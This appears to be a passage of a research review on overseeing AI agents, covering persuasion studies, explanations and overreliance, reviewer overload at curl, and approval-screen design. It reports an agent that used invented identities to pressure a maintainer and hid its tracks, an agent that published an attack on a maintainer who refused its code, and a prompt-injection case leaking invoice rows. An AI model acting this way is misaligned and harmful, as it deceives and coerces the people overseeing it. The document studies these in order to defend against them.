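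The researchers found no clear evidence that the list of tactics made the agent more effective overall. With about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even without the list, the agent was instructed to consider each user's personality and vulnerabilities. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who can give an agent a goal does not also have to supply persuasion tactics.

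The clerk should be harder to persuade than these participants were. They chose among unnamed, imaginary products and had nothing to lose, while the clerk has a supplier record to check against. An attacker also has to get the goal into the agent first. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a test of leading models, found that manipulation rates varied widely with the scenario and the wording of the instructions. The most extreme rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is not typical of deployed products. The models' ranking also changed from task to task, so a company can't rely on a single test to pick a safe model for its payments office.

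### A week of friendly conversation

Rapport takes longer to build. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, an investigation of romance scams, in which criminals befriend people for weeks before asking for money. For seven days, twenty-two volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. They believed both were people, but one was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks.

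On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust.

The comparison is imperfect. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have wanted one more than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, who chatted as part of their working day. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it may have done better partly because it was more attentive and available. A deployed agent has those advantages too. However, the clerk knows that the assistant is software, and sending 48,000 euros is a much bigger step than installing an app. The experiment shows that a model can use a week of pleasant conversation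 to get people to comply with a small request, but not how large that request could be.

Gressel and colleagues also tested a defence similar to one of OWASP's remedies for T15, filtering manipulated responses. They ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-scam conversations that covered the friendly stages, before any request for money. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or fewer, but every flag was a false alarm triggered by an innocent message. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a set of tax-scam conversations, which contained urgent and threatening language. Such a filter might stop an assistant that threatens the clerk with legal action, but it would probably miss one that asks for a favour after a year of friendly conversation.

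### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

Many designers have hoped that explanations would protect people, because a bad reason should make them suspicious of the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in studies with 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI advising them was about as accurate as they were. Some workers saw only its recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

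On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% with them.

The logic questions come closest to fake explainability. For every wrong option, the researchers wrote an argument that matched the one for the right option in tone and length. People who saw a polished argument for a wrong answer were more likely to choose that answer.

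An employer with an honest assistant might accept this tradeoff, since overall accuracy hardly changes. The tradeoff is worse if an attacker is involved, because the attacker only needs the explanation to work when the advice is wrong.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes in this task on their own, and so learned to rely on the AI less.

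*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines explanations that argue for falsehoods. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate how true news headlines or trivia statements were, before and after feedback from an AI. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict ("This is TRUE"), while others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated with OpenAI's older GPT-3 model and selected for quality.

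A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the reason lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the verdict had more than twice the effect of the reason.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but they measured persuasion by how far a person's rating moved, which favours deception. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can raise their rating only slightly, while a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

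Their findings on who resists deception are more useful to an employer. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected. Those who said they knew the topic well believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them. People were less convinced by a false headline when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, and the researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would not help the clerk much, because "The supplier has changed banks, so the account number is new" is a sensible argument based on a false claim.

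The results of the 2026 experiment with exam problems are less alarming than its abstract, which reports that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments raise acceptance "regardless of their correctness". Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers without any explanation, 54.0% with a reasoning trace and 58.0% with a one-sided argument. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance. Acceptance of right answers did rise noticeably, from 60.4% without an explanation to 75.0% with a trace.

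Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. This result is promising but could be due to chance, and Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining two possible answers instead of one. A hijacked agent that wrote both sides could also make a weak case against its own proposal.

When participants found a reasoning trace unhelpful, they rejected the answer about two-thirds of the time, and two-thirds of their judgments were right. A muddled explanation can therefore be a useful sign of an honest mistake, but it is a less reliable sign of an attack, because attackers have a strong incentive to make their explanations clear.

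### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Explanations sometimes protect people. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to pick a maze's true exit from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants in the first study, it also highlighted the route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

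In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept wrong exits less often. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but it is easy to follow a coloured line and see where it crosses a wall. Further studies supported this account. Explanations protected people better when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too.

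*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws from the conflicting research a general rule that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. The rule fits most of the experiments once the effort of checking the answer is compared with the effort of doing the task unaided.

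| Task | Doing it unaided | Checking the explanation | Effect on acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | About 17 seconds of reading | Reading the highlighted words, then the rest to see what they miss | Increase |
| Logic questions | About a minute of reasoning | Much the same reasoning | Increase |
| News headlines | Looking up the facts | Looking up the facts | Stronger belief in false headlines |
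| Exam problems | Too hard for most participants | Too hard for most participants | No clear change |
| Small mazes | Quick | About as quick | No change |
| Largest mazes | Slow | Following one line | Decrease |

Checking a route through a maze also catches a dishonest AI, because the AI did not draw the walls and every route to a wrong exit crosses one. The assistant's story about the new bank, by contrast, is consistent with the invoice, the attached notice and everything else the attacker has supplied. The clerk therefore needs more than an easy check, and has to check the explanation against something that neither the agent nor the attacker can change.

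A persuasive story can also lead the clerk to skip the check. In the earlier calculation, where one payment in a hundred to a new account was fraudulent, a check was worth 4.50 euros to the clerk and cost one euro. If the assistant's story convinces the clerk that the risk is only one in a thousand, the check seems worth 45 cents, less than it costs, so the clerk skips it even though the real risk has not changed.

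### Explanations from working agents

Experiments with real agents fit this account fairly well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes several studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a record of its steps. Participants found the record long and cumbersome, and they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than when they found one. Some of that gap is inevitable, because anyone who finds an error will lose confidence. Still, an approver who feels sure may have overlooked something. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews this research, an interface meant to help participants find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

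Other designs worked better. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of a coding agent's steps on 20 people who had used such agents. Participants answered questions about ten recorded sessions, such as where an error was or what caused it. They answered better and faster with the display than with the agent's ordinary text output.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that paused after each step and explained the formula it had just applied. Participants said these explanations helped them catch problems they would have overlooked, and they could describe the agent's work in more detail afterwards. Such explanations are easy to check in a spreadsheet because the formula and its result are both on the screen. One participant reported trusting the agent more "even though I was checking it manually". That trust is reasonable while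 the checking continues, but it may lead the person to check less in future.

These experiments covered ordinary mistakes by agents that were not trying to deceive anyone. A hijacked agent could describe each step falsely, and a neat display would make those descriptions more convincing. Approvers are safer relying on a record of each tool call that the surrounding software makes and stores where the agent can't change it.

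## What happens to people who must review the work that agents produce?

The clerk's company chose its assistant and can switch it off. Other people receive work from agents they did not choose. A programmer's colleagues have to check the code that the programmer's agent writes. The maintainers of an open-source project, many of them volunteers, get code and security reports from strangers' agents. These reviewers decide whether to accept the finished work.

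### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviewing code, and carefully reviewing each change takes an hour. The team can keep up when colleagues submit 36 changes a week, but not when those colleagues start using agents and submit 72.

If each review still takes an hour, the backlog grows by 32 changes a week. After ten weeks it reaches 320 changes, which would take eight weeks to clear even if nobody submitted more. To prevent a backlog, the team would have to cut the average review to 33 minutes. Approvers who skim approval requests are also spending less time on each one to keep up.

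The team can also find more reviewers, accept some changes unread or limit what people submit. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that people must not be the ones who check AI's work, because AI produces it at machine speed. That conclusion doesn't follow from speed alone if a team can turn work away, but a company that has ordered its staff to produce more can hardly refuse what they submit.

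### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it means accepting it.) By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

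The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company got through it mostly by moving review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

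Combined with the growth in volume, these figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have no comments, but the approval alone doesn't show that they read it.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is reassuring about faults that break something quickly and visibly, but it is much weaker evidence about other faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. The figure doesn't include security holes that nobody has exploited or code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Less careful review could even let more faults in while making people slower to find them.

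Developers also often repair a fault with a further change instead of undoing the first one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. But developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage. Their conclusion seems right for this company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and may not be typical.

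Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are.

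### Security reports at curl

Unlike a company, an open-source project has no authority to make the people who send it work slow down. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that in September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports of suspected vulnerabilities a week. He wrote that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days.

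curl was then paying rewards for genuine findings, and many people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes seven submissions arriving within 16 hours in January 2026. The project ended its rewards at the start of February.

The invented reports almost disappeared that spring, but the total kept growing. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) records that by April the project was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that about 15% of them described real vulnerabilities. The project received 18 reports on one day in May, which Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 compares to two months' worth two years earlier. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. If each took four hours to assess, a week at that rate would need 280 hours of work, or seven full-time people.

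Ending the rewards clearly did not reduce the number of reports. It may have discouraged invented ones, but AI models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much difference ending the rewards made.

Accurate reports also take more work to review. A maintainer can quickly close a report about a function that doesn't exist. When the fault is real, someone has to work out whether it could hurt a user, and the explanation now runs to hundreds of lines. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the common advice to ignore anything that involved AI. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and ignoring the real vulnerabilities among them would leave users exposed.

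In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers decided:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

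Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only five deserved the label that put them at the front of the queue. Somebody still has to read them all, because a maintainer who trusted the sender's good record and applied the fix suggested in the backwards report would have made curl less safe.

AI-generated vulnerability reports can cost far more to review than to produce. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Giving each finding 30 minutes of an engineer's time cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. The sender has little reason to be selective because the recipient pays for the review.

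### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the figures from May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

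Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The share patched rose from 6% to 12%, yet the unpatched backlog tripled. Some of that backlog is harmless, since many reports were too recent to have been fixed and maintainers may reasonably leave trivial bugs alone. The reports covered 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, so the burden on a particular project could be far lighter than curl's.

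Anthropic also has its own queue of findings awaiting human review. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step". It had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The security company VulnCheck doubts an earlier version of this figure (91.4%) because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many reported findings were duplicates, and the November totals exclude them. The curl results suggest that the disagreement may also come from counting different things. About 91% of the curl findings were real problems and 11% were vulnerabilities, so a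 firm that counts real bugs and a maintainer who counts threats to users can reach very different figures from the same list.

### Pressure on the person who can say no

An overloaded maintainer is also a better target for someone who wants bad code accepted. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an AI agent that tried to get bad code accepted into a real project in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set agents a difficult hacking exercise.

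An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A maintainer with 300 other changes waiting can check each one less carefully,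 and has more reason to welcome a change that several people seem to have checked already.

Reviewers can also face pressure after they refuse an agent's work. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

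How independently the agent acted is less certain. 404 Media warns that people overhype such agents, and that a social network supposedly for agents contained a lot of human activity presented as AI. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described a set-up with minimal supervision, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's account. Either way, a refusal that used to take a maintainer one click led to a public attack on him by name.

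People used similar methods before agents could. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz-utils, compression software found in most Linux systems. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project. Meanwhile other accounts, probably fake, were used to complain that the project's exhausted maintainer was too slow and to urge him to share control, which he eventually did. An agent could conduct the same conversation with many maintainers at once.

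### What reviewers have tried

Asking people to declare their use of AI did not work at curl. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that submitters answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Maintainers would learn little from a declaration now anyway, since every report involves AI. Stenberg would rather have reports open with a short paragraph that a person wrote. A demonstration of the flaw also helps because it saves the maintainer time, though requiring one will not deter many reports, since the sender can produce it with only "a prompt or two".

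Projects can control the size of the review queue directly by limiting submissions. In October 2026, curl cut the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not AI wrote them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. This stops one person with an agent from filling the queue and gives that person a reason to finish one change properly before starting another. It helps much less when many newcomers submit one change each or one person uses many accounts.

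The maintainers also refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief and the extra time they had for other work. No emergency occurred that month, but when the post was written it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause. A pause lets tired people rest, but the flaws remain, and attackers can look for them with the same tools.

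Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, which is why serious flaws stay private. The policy has attracted helpers, but they also submit their own changes, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 21 November 2026 that he now spends more of his time reviewing these. Someone he trusts must still approve the fixes, even though the public helps to sort the reports.

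People banned by curl could open a new account the next day. Requiring proof of identity would make each extra account harder to get, and would have hindered the false supporters in AISI's test. It would also turn away honest volunteers who prefer a pseudonym, and it would not show whether the code is safe. The xz-utils attack relied entirely on Jia Tan's good record. An easier precaution is to ignore encouragement from strangers and count approvals only from maintainers the project already knows.

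Automated triage, in which a model sorts or summarises submissions for people, is already common. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to review first. Checking whether AI comments on the changes under review were valid was a new task, and 89% did it. The survey does not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume, though teams with the most to review may be the most eager to adopt it.

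Triage helps reviewers most when the sender does it. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers can run the same models themselves, so a stranger who forwards a model's output contributes almost nothing. The scarce work is finding out which reports are real. Anthropic's outside firms do that work before a report reaches a maintainer, and a sender could go further by holding back findings that would barely affect anyone. In the first week of December, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 25 more findings, all of low severity. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 that the maintainers already had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and put the whole batch aside until after the next release.

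## What should an approval request show?

A person who approves an agent's action has only the request to go on. If the request leaves out a fact they need for the decision, reading it more carefully will not help. By contrast, a curl maintainer who doubts a proposed change can read all of it, run it and discard it.

A common fault in approval requests is showing a command without its effect. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose user had asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The user had to work out from the code that a single word would change. The request also included an option to allow that editing command in future without asking, although the same command can damage any other file.

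Another fault is showing the agent's paraphrase instead of the action. "Pay the usual supplier's March invoice" is easy to read, but it gives the clerk nothing to compare with the company's records.

### Who writes the request

The software that runs a tool call has the exact call, so it can build the approval request directly from it. For a payment, the request would show the payee, account number and amount, with the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled as the agent's own words. An attacker who controls the agent then can't change the account shown without also changing the account that would be paid.

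*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared approval requests written by the agent with requests that trusted software produced from the actual call. The approvers were fifteen language models, not people. They caught 30% of the attacks when the agent wrote the request and 98% when the software did. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The result shows that the software's version contained enough information to catch nearly all the attacks, but a person who has already reviewed dozens of requests may not read it.

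Even the exact text of a shell command may show little about what it will do, as with the project setup script described earlier. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the user's real files. The user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user.

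This method works only for effects the software can hold back. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks before it lets a command open sensitive files. A bank transfer also needs a decision beforehand.

### Consent to one exact action

An accurate request protects the approver only if the software then does what the request showed. *Approval Laundering* (2026) shows that a coding agent's software can run a different action from the one a person approved.

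To prevent this, the software can store the call it displayed and run only that stored call. The clerk's approval then covers only a payment of 48,000 euros to one account. If the account or the amount changes afterwards, the approval lapses, and the software rechecks the payment and asks the clerk again. The software should compare the payment with the stored call immediately before paying, since a paused run can wait for hours. If the action sends a file, the approval should cover the file's contents as well as its name.

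Strict binding produces more requests, because an agent that retries with slightly different arguments needs a new approval each time. A saved rule that approves all payments to a supplier avoids these extra requests, but it also removes the protection that binding provides.

### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

A request can show the exact action without showing what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an agent reconcile supplier invoices. The agent is allowed to send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only".

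1. The agent reads the invoices and a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
2. It follows the instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. An approver who checks all three finds nothing wrong and sends the auditor what the user wanted to keep back. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, because the approver can detect it only from the earlier steps. Sending a file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which the approver can see in the request itself. Most of the systems with runtime approval that Wang and colleagues surveyed request approval for single commands or calls, so they are poorly suited to revealing cumulative failures.

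Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to bring the missing history into the request. It follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the actual tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, and check again if they change.
- State the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps.
- Link every claim to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

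In the example, the top of the screen shows the quote "summary totals only". The text just above the buttons is "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", along with a note that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the two statements.

The recorder can make the connection because it tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorder gives the new file the ancestry of all of them:

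L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything from some of those inputs. Ancestry alone is also not enough, because legitimate totals come from raw rows too. The recorder must also store the operation so that the software can distinguish a sum of the rows from a copy of them.

### The Ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues tested the Ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four screens. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

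| Screen | Information shown | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Action-grounded | Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and every earlier event as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, linked, with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

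The rate of harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. Only the comparison between the log and the Ledger tests how the facts are arranged, and its result is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the Ledger. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 7.9 points lower with the Ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The evidence that people decided faster with the Ledger is slightly stronger. The difference was about five seconds, and its interval only just excluded zero.

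People with the Ledger also refused more harmless requests than people with the conventional screen, so part of the reduction in harmful approvals came from refusing more of everything. But a rough signal detection calculation from the totals suggests that they were also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for the conventional screen.

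The Ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the Ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram might work better.

Harmful requests would also be far rarer in an office than in this experiment. At the speeds in the table, a developer with 200 requests a day would need about an hour and 50 minutes to answer them with the Ledger, versus 54 minutes with the conventional screen. At the experiment's refusal rates, the developer would turn down 28 harmless requests a day instead of 17. Few people would put up with that for long, so a request this detailed is practical only for a small number of actions.

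### When the record is incomplete

The volunteers saw correct statements about each file's history. In real use, the monitoring software has to work out that history itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately. Of 120 harmful actions, it flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone, including actions for which it lacked evidence. They tested this on two agents that used small open models. In 120 attacked runs each, blocking reduced the number of times harmful actions went through from 52 to six with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to seven with Qwen3-8B. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues propose letting the monitor decide clear cases and sending people the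 uncertain ones, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

When the researchers stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's own restriction, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alerts tripled. A general warning that "this action involves financial data" would therefore be a poor substitute for quoting the user's restriction, "summary totals only".

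The monitor caught 51 of 80 when parts of the event record were missing. A gap like this could also mislead the approver, because a history that looks clean is a good reason to approve. Flagging missing evidence helps only if the software can tell that it is missing. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they catch.

### Faster checking and false confidence

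*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* gives some idea of what such a study might find, although it concerns finished answers rather than pending actions. In its last experiment, 12 people judged answers from a web-browsing agent. A new display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of each task, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

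People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy barely changed, at 37 of 48 answers with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary one. The groups were too small to establish the size of this effect, but a plausible explanation is that a green check mark looks like the result of a check. *HANSEL* (2026), which tested interactive evidence for web agents' answers, also reports more efficient checking and higher confidence.

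In an earlier round, 12 people tried three kinds of summary, and several accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, which addresses the problem of people missing an agent's guesses. When an agent could not find an aquarium's youth price, it estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed. A request should therefore also state what the agent looked for but did not find.

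People watching an agent work on a screen can also miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants saw the agent's written plan beside a recording of its browser. Eight of the 22 said they switched between the two and often missed actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Supervision still helped with some tricks. Participants avoided harmful pre-selected settings 80% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 33% when working alone. When a page falsely implied that they had to register, they succeeded 25% of the time when supervising and 40% when alone. Only about ten people tried each version of a task, and stopping the task could count as success.

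Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent stopped and asked about it. This is a reason to put important facts in the request rather than in a running commentary beside it. The researchers recommend that a confirmation also show what the agent inspected and which options it considered.

### Delays and forced choices

A designer can also make people think before they answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

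When the AI was wrong, people given an immediate suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The delays and forced choices raised this to 27%, but people with no AI managed 49%. These designs also reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48%. The three designs did not differ clearly from each other. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, they made almost no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%).

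People found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that lets its staff choose the approval screen they like most may end up with the least protective one. On some measures, the designs' benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A 30-second wait on each of the clerk's forty daily payments would take 20 minutes a day. It might also achieve little, because a payment request, unlike the picture of the meal, doesn't contain the information needed to judge it.

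Asking reviewers questions about an agent's plan has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People who first answered questions about a plan's assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, significantly fewer than people who answered "what if" questions but not significantly fewer than people who answered none. After adjustment for individual differences, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgments than no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them overlooked the most errors.

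*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests letting people choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal, and having them record their own view before they see the agent's. For a payment, the software could ask the clerk to enter the supplier's account number from the company's records before it displays the number on the invoice. The clerk would then have to compare the two numbers, which is the only comparison that can expose the fraud. If the software can read those records, though, it should compare the numbers itself.

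### The invoice request, before and after

The payment request from the invoice example could look like this before and after a redesign. The account numbers are invented.

| Part of the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Not shown | You asked: "Pay the supplier's invoice." |
| Action | Pay the supplier's March invoice | Pay 48,000 euros to the account ending 7730 |
| Comparison | The amount matches the purchase order | The amount matches the purchase order. The supplier record lists a different account, ending 4182 |
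| Source of the account number | Not shown | An attachment to an email received today. No other source found |
| Effect | Not shown | Sends money to an account the company has never paid. The bank may be unable to recover it |
| Assistant's explanation | "Due on Friday. Everything is in order." | Unverified: "The supplier changed banks in the spring." |
| Choices | Approve, Reject | Hold and call the supplier on the number in our records, Reject, Pay this account |

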